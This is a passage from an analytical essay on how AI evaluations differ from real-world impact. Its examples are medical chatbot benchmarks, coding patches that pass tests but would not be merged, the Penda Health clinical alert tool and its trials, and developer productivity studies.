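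The division of the 31 points into 12 and 19 depends on the order of the steps. Suppose that allowing a conversation makes no difference when a doctor has written the opening message, because the message is complete and no follow-up questions are needed. If the researchers had introduced conversation first, that step would not have lowered the score, and the switch to patients' own messages would have accounted for all 31 points. The total stays the same because both routes start at 95% and end at 64%. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters and treat the individual contributions as a rough ranking.

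The split between 31 and 30 also depends on the order of the steps, although they don't discuss this. Their total for task assumptions is fixed only if both task steps come before the outcome step. Nobody tested how users would do if they instead read the model's reply to a doctor's complete prompt, which was right 95% of the time, and then gave their own answer. They might have lost 15 points at that stage, or 45.

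The four figures are also hard to compare because the 95%, 83% and 64% appear to score what the model wrote, while the 34% scores what a person wrote. The last step makes that change deliberately, but the scoring rule affects the two kinds of answer differently. An answer counts as correct if any condition in it is correct, which favours long lists, and the LLMs suggested more conditions than users wrote down. A user who understood the advice perfectly but wrote only the likeliest condition could therefore be marked wrong. A user could also be marked correct for naming a condition the model never mentioned.

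Raman and colleagues explain little about how they arrived at 83% and 64%. Bean and colleagues' figures for relevant conditions mentioned in conversation average 68.6%. With that number in place of 64%, task assumptions account for about 26 points and the outcome step for about 35. "Around half" still fairly describes either split, but the exact numbers should not be quoted as a finding about medical chatbots. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that one study can only illustrate their method. They want benchmark designers to support it with "BenchmarkCards" that list assumptions and with evaluation in stages.

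The decomposition also leaves out the choice of action. Accuracy on that choice fell only about 12 points between model and user, from 56% to 44%, so even with no drop the tool would have been wrong almost half the time.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Raman and colleagues contrast health care with programming, where they consider evaluations "representative of deployment". This is a reasonable view, because a computer can run code in a copy of the real project without risk to anyone. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 problems that people reported in real open-source software. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the model receives the code as it was before the fix and a description of the problem, which is what a maintainer would see. The model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and automated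 tests check whether it solves the problem without breaking anything else.

Even here, a patch can pass the test without doing the job. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review patches as they would in real life. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers 296 patches by five models.

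Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance was still 24 points below the automated score on average, compared with 35 points without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

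Some of the rejected patches had not fixed the problem or had broken something else, and the tests should have caught this. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were not designed to detect those faults, so the mistake there is to read a 60% score as meaning that a model can deal with 60% of a project's problems.

METR is cautious about its conclusions because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. It also thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. A small check of 27 problems found one where the tests had rejected a valid patch, so the assumption looks reasonable but not exact.

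Some benchmarks from 2026 try to measure acceptability directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks, which more than 20 maintainers set from their own projects. The maintainers also wrote down what they would require before accepting a solution. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion classed as a blocker. Automated tests check whether the code works, other checks catch unnecessary changes, and an LLM judges qualities such as readability. If the model writes tests, the benchmark runs them on the original faulty code, where they should fail.

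One task was to send all of a program's warning messages through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, the model Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was the same either way, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of these warnings would move. The maintainer's criterion caught this problem, which a test of the output would miss.

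Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more blockers than the previous version. Some of these require the model to do things that the instructions only imply, such as fixing a bug in two places when the user has mentioned one. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. A buyer who compared the two models on the previous version would have seen a gap of about 10 points, but the gap on the new version is about 28.

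A score of 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the solutions, because solutions that clear every blocker can still lose marks for style. The share that clears every blocker is therefore at least as high as the score. The benchmark also applies criteria that maintainers wrote beforehand instead of having them review the solutions, and METR's 68% shows how far maintainers' decisions during review can depart from a settled standard. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such products.

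Even so, a software maintainer judges the patch itself and can write down in advance much of what matters. A designer can build those criteria into the benchmark and test part of the outcome assumption without a new study of users each time. This is much harder in medicine, where the designer would have to write down in advance what will make a frightened person with a headache call an ambulance.

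### Would better benchmarks or stronger models close the gap?

Better benchmarks can measure much of the loss that comes from assumptions about the task. *VeriSim* (2026) made simulated patients communicate badly, and medical LLMs lost roughly 16 to 22 percentage points. OpenBioLLM-70B, for example, fell from 79.2% to 63.1%, and the much smaller BioMistral-7B fell from 64.2% to 41.8%. Developers can find and work on this kind of weakness before involving any patients.

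But simulated patients have to fail in the ways real ones do, and designers often check something easier. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which is based on general practice records, two senior physicians audited 32 simulated consultations. They judged whether each statement matched the record, whether a real patient could plausibly have said it, and whether the simulated patient stayed in character, for example by giving vague answers. The simulation did well on all three, but the audit did not show whether real patients would get the same results from the models. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates simulated patients with depression, cites work by Naous and colleagues showing that over-cooperative simulated users may inflate a system's measured performance. Bean and colleagues' results fit that pattern. They gave the same tool to real participants and simulated patients, and the simulated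 patients did much better. Such a comparison is a more convincing check than an audit.

Stronger models could help with both kinds of loss. Andrew Bean argued in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, and technology companies are working on this. A model that asked when the headache began would depend less on the user's first message. A model that gave one clear recommendation, with a reason, would also leave the user less to sort through than one that offered two or three possibilities. A new model may therefore make users more likely to act on its advice, which is consistent with Raman and colleagues' distinction. They argue that a benchmark cannot show whether users do so.

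There is little evidence yet on how much of the gap newer models have closed. Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, so their 34% is not an estimate for current ones. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit, and their data gives some reason for doubt. Llama 3 scored highest when tested alone and Command R+ lowest, yet Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and its users then named the fewest. The differences in what the models mentioned and what their users named are small enough to be chance, but a better score when tested alone did not guarantee a better result with users.

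A more recent benchmark, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested three LLMs on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was, which is evidence that newer models still make errors of their own. As a benchmark, it does not measure whether people have become better at using them.

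Raman and colleagues answer the objection about stronger models by arguing that high-stakes fields need proper evaluation however capable the models become. Their argument is a good reason to check whether the gap has closed, but it isn't evidence that the gap remains.

They also suggest changing the setting to make the benchmark's assumption true, for instance by sending reminders so that users do what the model recommended. A health service could go further and let a chatbot book the urgent appointment itself. The user would then have fewer chances to ignore the chatbot's advice, whether it was good or bad. That would be a bad idea with the models that Bean and colleagues tested, which recommended the wrong action in 44% of cases when they had all the facts.

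## Whether users see, follow and correctly judge the tool's advice

In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of users then named one. Medical training does not always solve this problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

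For a tool's advice to be used well, it has to arrive before the decision, and the user has to see it, understand it, and then act on it if it is right or reject it if it is wrong. Suppose the invented ward tool produces 100 correct warnings. Ninety arrive in time, and nurses see 80% of those, understand 90% of what they see and act on 70% of what they understand. No step loses more than 30% of the warnings, but nurses act on only 45 of the 100. If the tool also produces 20 false warnings and nurses treat them the same way, they will respond needlessly to nine. Urging nurses to act on every warning would increase both the correct responses and the needless ones.

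Trust, the belief that a tool's advice is usually good, and satisfaction with the tool are both different from uptake. A nurse who trusts the tool may still miss a warning on a busy shift, and one who distrusts it may follow its advice because that is the quickest way to close a pop-up.

AI Consult is an unusually well-documented case. The tool checks clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and are not doctors. Both versions of the tool used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

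### Version 1: high ratings and little effect

Version 1, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button in the records system and chose a type, such as a short summary or a treatment plan. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found from the system's logs that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024, although the share rose from 4% to 47% over that time. Both figures may be right, since the 60% could describe a later month or a narrower set of visits.

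Interviews partly explained why clinicians didn't use the tool. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar and they felt confident. That is reasonable for a common cold, but a tool that clinicians must choose to consult will rarely catch mistakes they don't suspect. Unreliable internet connections also delayed the tool's answers.

The ratings gave no hint of these problems. Clinicians rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

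However, clinicians often changed nothing after receiving the tool's answers. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used version 1. In 62% of them, the clinician made no changes in response. In 362 visits, the clinician kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the tool. The review covered only the longest of the four types of answer, which accounted for 15% of requests, so the short summaries may have had more effect.

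Agweyu and colleagues also calculate that clinicians followed 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice. These figures are not comparable, because clinicians had to change their plan to follow beneficial advice but could follow some harmful advice by doing nothing. When the researchers audited the harmful answers that reviewers had classed as major safety concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing an unsuitable treatment the clinician had already chosen. Both percentages may therefore reflect a tendency to keep the original plan rather than a preference for harmful advice.

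The panel judged 7.8% of the answers harmful, whereas Penda's own quality team had earlier reviewed 100 cases and found no unsafe answers. If the true rate was 7.8%, 100 cases would almost certainly include at least one harmful answer, so the two groups probably applied different standards.

### Version 2: getting alerts to clinicians in time

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians didn't have to ask for advice. Version 2 checks the record in the background whenever a clinician finishes filling in an important field, such as diagnosis or medication. A green tick means the check found no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert marks a possible safety problem and appears as a pop-up. The clinician has to acknowledge the alert before continuing but does not have to follow its advice.

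Much of the design work concerned timing. Penda first tried checking the record only when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, do better on difficult medical questions, but Penda judged that a quick answer mattered more.

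The other danger was alert fatigue, in which people get so many unhelpful alerts that they begin to ignore all of them. In early tests, red alerts appeared because patients' histories lacked details that Penda's clinicians did not normally record. If a clinician acknowledged a red alert while still typing, the system checked the half-written notes, which could set off another red alert. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. A benchmark might well have scored some of these alerts as correct, because a fuller history is usually better. But they were a nuisance in a busy clinic, and Penda changed the triggers and thresholds.

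Penda discovered another serious problem only when its staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic after the launch. Many clinicians were getting the tool's feedback too late. The tool had slowed down as more clinicians used it at once, which testing before the launch had not revealed. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average wait below three seconds. Penda also learned that some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so even an instant alert came too late.

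After a bad outcome, it can be impossible to tell whether a clinician missed the tool's advice or saw it and did not follow it. Early in the rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels died after a visit to a clinician who had access to AI Consult. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a further check of the baby's breathing. At that stage, red alerts did not always appear on screen and the system did not record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

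### The "left in red" rate

Penda's main measure of uptake was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final check of at least one part of the record was still red. When a clinician changes a decision after an alert, the tool checks again and will probably show yellow or green, but the visit stays red if the clinician changes nothing.

Penda gave version 2 to about half its clinicians and, for the rest, logged the alerts without showing them. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians who could see the alerts were fixing hardly more problems than those who could not.

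In March 2025, after the first month, Penda added coaching, measurement and recognition. Managers and respected colleagues explained the tool and coached clinicians individually, and training sessions covered real cases in which acting on an alert had improved care. Penda told each clinician their own "left in red" rate and how it compared with their colleagues' rates, which surprised many of them. It also recognised the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. Some clinicians did not respond to these efforts, and the rate among the least responsive rose again towards the end.

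The measure is easy to collect and covers every visit, but it counts every disagreement with the tool as a failure. Korom and colleagues compared the colours with ratings by independent doctors who reviewed the same records.

| Tool's final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in the tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
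| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

A red alert about treatment was a useful warning that the doctors might object, but the colour for tests did not help predict their objections. Even for treatment, the doctors found no significant error in about a third of the visits left in red. A clinician who clears every red alert is therefore probably making some unnecessary changes, and by the end at least a tenth of clinicians were leaving no visits in red. Clinicians may also be able to clear an alert by writing fuller notes, without treating the patient any differently.

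### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the records

The rollout also provided the data for Korom and colleagues' quality-improvement study of 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. (The group sizes in the paper add up to only 39,579, probably because someone swapped two digits in the size of the tool group. The paper lists 20,589 visits for that group, but OpenAI lists 20,859, which fits the headline total.) Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians in each clinic got the tool. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which group a visit belonged to, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

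From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, than those without it. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

OpenAI funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis and writing. The doctors did not know which clinicians had the tool, so OpenAI's involvement is unlikely to have biased their ratings much, but it could have influenced which analyses the paper emphasises.

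A greater weakness is that the doctors judged the care only from records. By the end, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes than those without it, about 600 characters compared with 490. A clinician who tells a patient to come back if the fever lasts, but doesn't write it down, will appear to have made an error. The tool may therefore have improved the records more than the care.

When Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had no answer from about 60% of patients.

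### The 2026 trial: no clear effect on patients

Four days after the rollout ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a randomised trial of an almost identical tool in Penda's clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family doctors who did not know which group each patient was in decided which events counted as treatment failure.

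Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%), which slightly favours the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool because a value below 1 means lower odds of failure in the tool group.

This can happen because the adjustment accounts for which clinic and clinician each patient visited. The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 in the tool group and 585 in the control group. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect of this imbalance.

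| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

Patients do better with the tool at each clinic, but the tool looks worse overall because three-quarters of its patients went to clinic A, where failure is more common with or without the tool. Comparing patients within each clinic gives an odds ratio for failure of about 0.75.

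The adjusted figure is the better estimate for the real trial too, but it does not establish a benefit, because the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

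The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, neutral in 4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Uptake was therefore either 20% or 77%, depending on whether partly following the advice counts, and the panel's verdicts suggest that it often should not. The panel objected to 716 decisions, but clinicians ignored the advice entirely in only 232 cases and followed it fully in 195. Even if the panel objected to all of those, the other 289 objections must concern clinicians who followed part of the advice. That is half of all the partial cases, and the real share is probably much higher, because the panel had little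 reason to object when a clinician fully followed sound advice. A clinician who partly follows the advice might add a missing diagnosis of anaemia but not investigate its cause. This would count as a success in a log that records only whether the clinician changed something.

The panel relied on the records, and a clinician may have known that a patient could not afford a test or had already gone home. But such reasons seem unlikely to excuse most of the 716 decisions.

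### Did coaching make the difference?

One possible reading of the two studies is that the tool needed coaching to help patients. In 2025 Penda coached its clinicians, and errors fell. In the trial, Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, and patients did no better.

Some of the evidence suggests that the tool's benefit depends on how clinicians respond to its alerts. The "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, fell after coaching began. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and by 13% afterwards. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16 minutes with the tool and 13 minutes without it. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so clinicians there may have put less effort into dealing with alerts.

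But other things besides coaching changed after the first month. Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts, and clinicians had had time to get used to it. The increase from 4% to 13% is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals overlap and a rough calculation from them puts the difference just short of statistical significance.

A more basic objection is that the two studies do not conflict, so there is no difference for coaching to explain. The 2025 study's headline result is about errors in records, while the trial's is about patient outcomes. Both studies found better records. In the trial, reviewers looked at 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times higher with the tool. Neither study found a significant change in patient outcomes, even with coaching in the 2025 study.

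Many of the trial's clinicians had probably been through the coaching campaign too, because the trial took place in the same network just after it. To find out what coaching adds, Penda would have to give all its clinicians the tool and coach a random half.

The low rate of treatment failure is a simpler explanation for the lack of a clear effect on patients. The doctors in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial, so most errors do not lead to a failure within two weeks. If failures fell in proportion to treatment errors, a 13% reduction in errors would lower failures from 20 to about 17 per 1,000 patients.

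The trial had too few patients to detect such a small change, mainly because its designers had planned for the failure rate to halve, from 20 per 1,000 to 10. An odds ratio of 0.77 implies a fall to between 15 and 16. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 40,000 to 50,000 patients on similar assumptions. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the imprecision partly to a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, the same as in their sample-size calculation.

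They also suggest that Penda's care was already good, which left less to improve. Penda audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, and an earlier system of automatic reminders had helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. This is hard to reconcile with treatment errors in half of all visits, unless most of those errors were too minor to affect recovery. That is possible, since many illnesses in primary care get better on their own. Other errors, such as missing high blood pressure, may do harm only years later.

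The tool may also have changed clinicians' notes more than their decisions. In the trial, clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% without it, not a significant difference. Antibiotic use for fever was also similar in both groups, but that comparison covered only 315 patients.

Low event rates are enough to explain why the trial found no significant effect on patients. The true effect could have been even smaller if existing care was already good or if the improvements appeared only in the notes.

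### Following advice that is wrong

Penda worked to make clinicians follow alerts more often, but clinicians can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

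*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on errors of commission. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

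Explaining the tool's advice may not help users judge it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

The mammogram experiment probably exaggerates the danger at Penda. Thirty per cent of the experiment's later suggestions were wrong, compared with about 4% of the red alerts in the Penda trial. An alert at Penda also challenges something the clinician has already written, which may make clinicians less likely to accept it without thinking. Of the 1,000 red alerts, the panel considered 918 sound and 42 unsafe or inappropriate. Following all of them would have left patients better off overall unless the average piece of bad advice did more than about 20 times as much harm as the average piece of good advice did good. Patients would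 do better still if clinicians rejected the 42. A pilot can check whether users reject bad advice by reporting separately how often they follow sound and unsound advice.

Errors of omission may be a greater risk with this tool, because the green tick looks like approval. Penda added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear, so some already took the absence of an alert as a sign that they could carry on. Yet the doctors in the 2025 study found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the tool's final colour for treatment was green. Clinicians with the tool still made fewer errors overall, so any false reassurance did not cancel out the benefit in the records. But the "left in red" rate cannot detect false reassurance, because it counts all those green visits as successes.

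## When a pilot's own measure of success misleads

Penda's "left in red" rate is a proxy outcome, an easily measured stand-in for the result that matters. Penda wanted healthier patients, but it could count unresolved alerts every day. Many organisations judge AI pilots by other proxies, such as user ratings, estimates of time saved or experts' opinions of written records.

### What makes a proxy trustworthy

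Medical researchers have long used proxies, which they call surrogate endpoints. A trial of a heart drug might measure blood pressure because waiting for strokes and deaths would take years. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives two conditions for trusting such a measure. The proxy must be closely associated with the real outcome among patients, and, across trials, treatments' effects on the proxy must predict their effects on the real outcome.

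A correlation among patients does not show that a treatment that improves one outcome will improve the other. In breast cancer, patients whose tumours disappear after drug treatment tend to live longer, but a drug that clears tumours in more patients may do little for survival. *Timing and extent of response in colorectal cancer* cites an analysis of randomised trials in which the treatments' effects on tumour disappearance accounted for only 9% of their effects on long-term prognosis.

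The hospital with the invented ward tool could make the same mistake. On well-staffed shifts, nurses answer more warnings and also notice declining patients sooner on their own. Answered warnings would therefore correlate with good outcomes even if the tool were useless. If managers pressed nurses on busy shifts to answer every warning, the proxy would improve without any benefit to patients.

A treatment can improve a proxy measure and still do harm. Manyara and colleagues describe drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Doctors took this effect as a sign that fewer patients would die, but later evidence showed that the drugs increased deaths.

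*Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that researchers need several trials to validate a proxy, because each trial provides only one pair of effects to compare, the effect on the proxy and the effect on the real outcome. Even then, the link between the two may not hold for a different treatment or group of patients. Hardly any AI pilot can meet this standard, because it requires several trials of similar tools that measured both.

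### A medical tool that its users liked

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) judged one tool by several measures, so readers can see how much the results differ between measures. They worked in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors.

A health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan. An LLM commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. The study's registry entry, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, 2025), lists the model as a September 2024 version of o1-mini. A physician then examined and treated the patient independently, so neither version of the plan affected anyone's care. The physician then rated both versions without knowing which one the LLM had influenced.

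The study covered 660 visits. Until late February 2025, a software error caused physicians to always see the original plan first, so Abaluck and colleagues used only the 491 later visits for the blinded comparison. Their main results include ratings for about 450 of these.

By the usual measures of a pilot, the tool did well. Workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of visits, their diagnoses in 41% and the tests they ordered in 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care. They reported an error by the LLM in only 0.5% of visits, yet in a final survey 56% of workers agreed that its advice had contained errors. Reporting an error during a visit required a written explanation, which may have discouraged reports.

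The physicians who had seen the same patients found little or no improvement. They identified errors in 64% of the original plans, so there was plenty to correct, but the LLM's advice lowered that share by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The share of plans that lacked a necessary medicine fell from 38.3% to 35.8%. Diagnoses did not improve, and the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. The study found weak evidence that the advice prevented a severely harmful plan for about one patient in 100. That would be valuable, but a larger study would have to confirm it.

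The laboratory results were mixed. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. Workers who followed the LLM's advice dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the LLM had told the worker to confirm a positive result before treating the patient, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

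The advice also led workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, one of which was positive. Testing 27 symptomatic patients at random would have found about three cases. One of the 15 added tests for urinary tract infections was positive, which is slightly better than random testing, but a single case is weak evidence. Workers' plans were no more likely than before to include the right treatment for the three conditions.

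### Why a better record may not mean better care

Three academic physicians also reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, with two rating each case. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the error rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. In the on-site physicians' ratings of the same patients, the error rate fell by about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The academics clearly favoured the revised plans when asked which would do less harm, while the on-site physicians slightly favoured the originals. Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because the on-site ratings were unusually bad or had changed a lot, so the percentages do not apply to all 660 visits.

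Reviewers who judge care from records can be misled because they mostly see whether a record makes sense. Suppose a woman tells a health worker about her fever but not about the cough she has had for a month. The worker records the fever, a diagnosis of malaria and a malaria drug. An LLM suggests testing for malaria first, correcting the dose and asking her to return if the fever lasts. The revised note is more detailed and coherent, so a reviewer would prefer it. A physician who heard about the cough would suspect tuberculosis and find both plans inadequate.

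This could help explain why the tool at Penda improved the records with no clear effect on patients. It fits the Kano study less well, because the academics there could also read the on-site physician's notes and the test results. They would have known about the cough if the physician had written it down.

Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted workers to do more for these patients, and the academics rated this extra care more highly than the on-site physicians did. The academics had four years of postgraduate training and may have recognised a long-term benefit that the on-site physicians missed. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more treatment would work. The study cannot show who was right, but a pilot that used only the academics' ratings would have reported a clear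 success.

Abaluck and colleagues also tested whether better information would improve the LLM's advice. They ran it again with the physician's account of the symptoms instead of the worker's, and its advice on laboratory tests came closer to the physician's decisions. But missing information was only part of the problem, because the LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

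The health workers did not filter out the bad advice either. The LLM made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient, and workers followed about a third of them. Of all the recommendations, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those that workers followed, which is barely better than if they had chosen at random. They followed about 37% of the recommendations that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. They had been warned in training that the LLM could be wrong and that they should adopt only advice they agreed with.

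The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, because physicians ordered no blood test for about nine in ten of the patients who turned out to have anaemia. Some advice that moved a worker's plan away from the physician's may therefore have been good. The workers' plans were never carried out, so the study did not directly measure effects on patients' health. But the physicians' ratings, the laboratory results and the comparison of plans all suggest a small benefit at best, and only the users and the academics were enthusiastic.

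### Developers who felt faster

Users can also misjudge speed, even though it seems easier to judge than the quality of medical care. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 software developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI use.

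The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The measured result also relied on developers' own records of how long they worked, although screen recordings provided a check. Random assignment made the result more reliable, because a developer can time a task done with AI but can only guess how long the same task would have taken without it.

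Becker and colleagues also avoided counting lines of code or completed changes, which some earlier studies had used as measures. AI may write longer code that does the same job, and developers may split one piece of work into several submissions. Either would make a team look more productive even if it had got nothing more done.

The slowdown applies to tools from early 2025 and to experts in large, familiar projects with high standards. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that AI would slow down other developers or that later tools would have the same effect.

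From August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial, and 4% less for 47 new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse.

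METR's argument depends on developers knowing which tasks benefit most from AI. They misjudged its average effect in 2025, but may still be good at telling suitable tasks from unsuitable ones. One developer reported not submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, a difference so large that the developer is unlikely to have imagined it. The newer tools therefore probably made developers faster, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

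A separate METR survey in May 2026 suggests that knowing about such errors may make people more cautious. Technical workers told METR that AI had roughly doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind.

An organisation that wants a fair comparison should run it early in the pilot. Once users depend on a tool, or believe they do, it is hard to find anyone willing to work without it.

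### Time savings from Microsoft Copilot

Governments have relied heavily on users' estimates in their trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Excel and Teams. The largest British trial gave it to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, and 82% of users said they would not want to go back to working without it.

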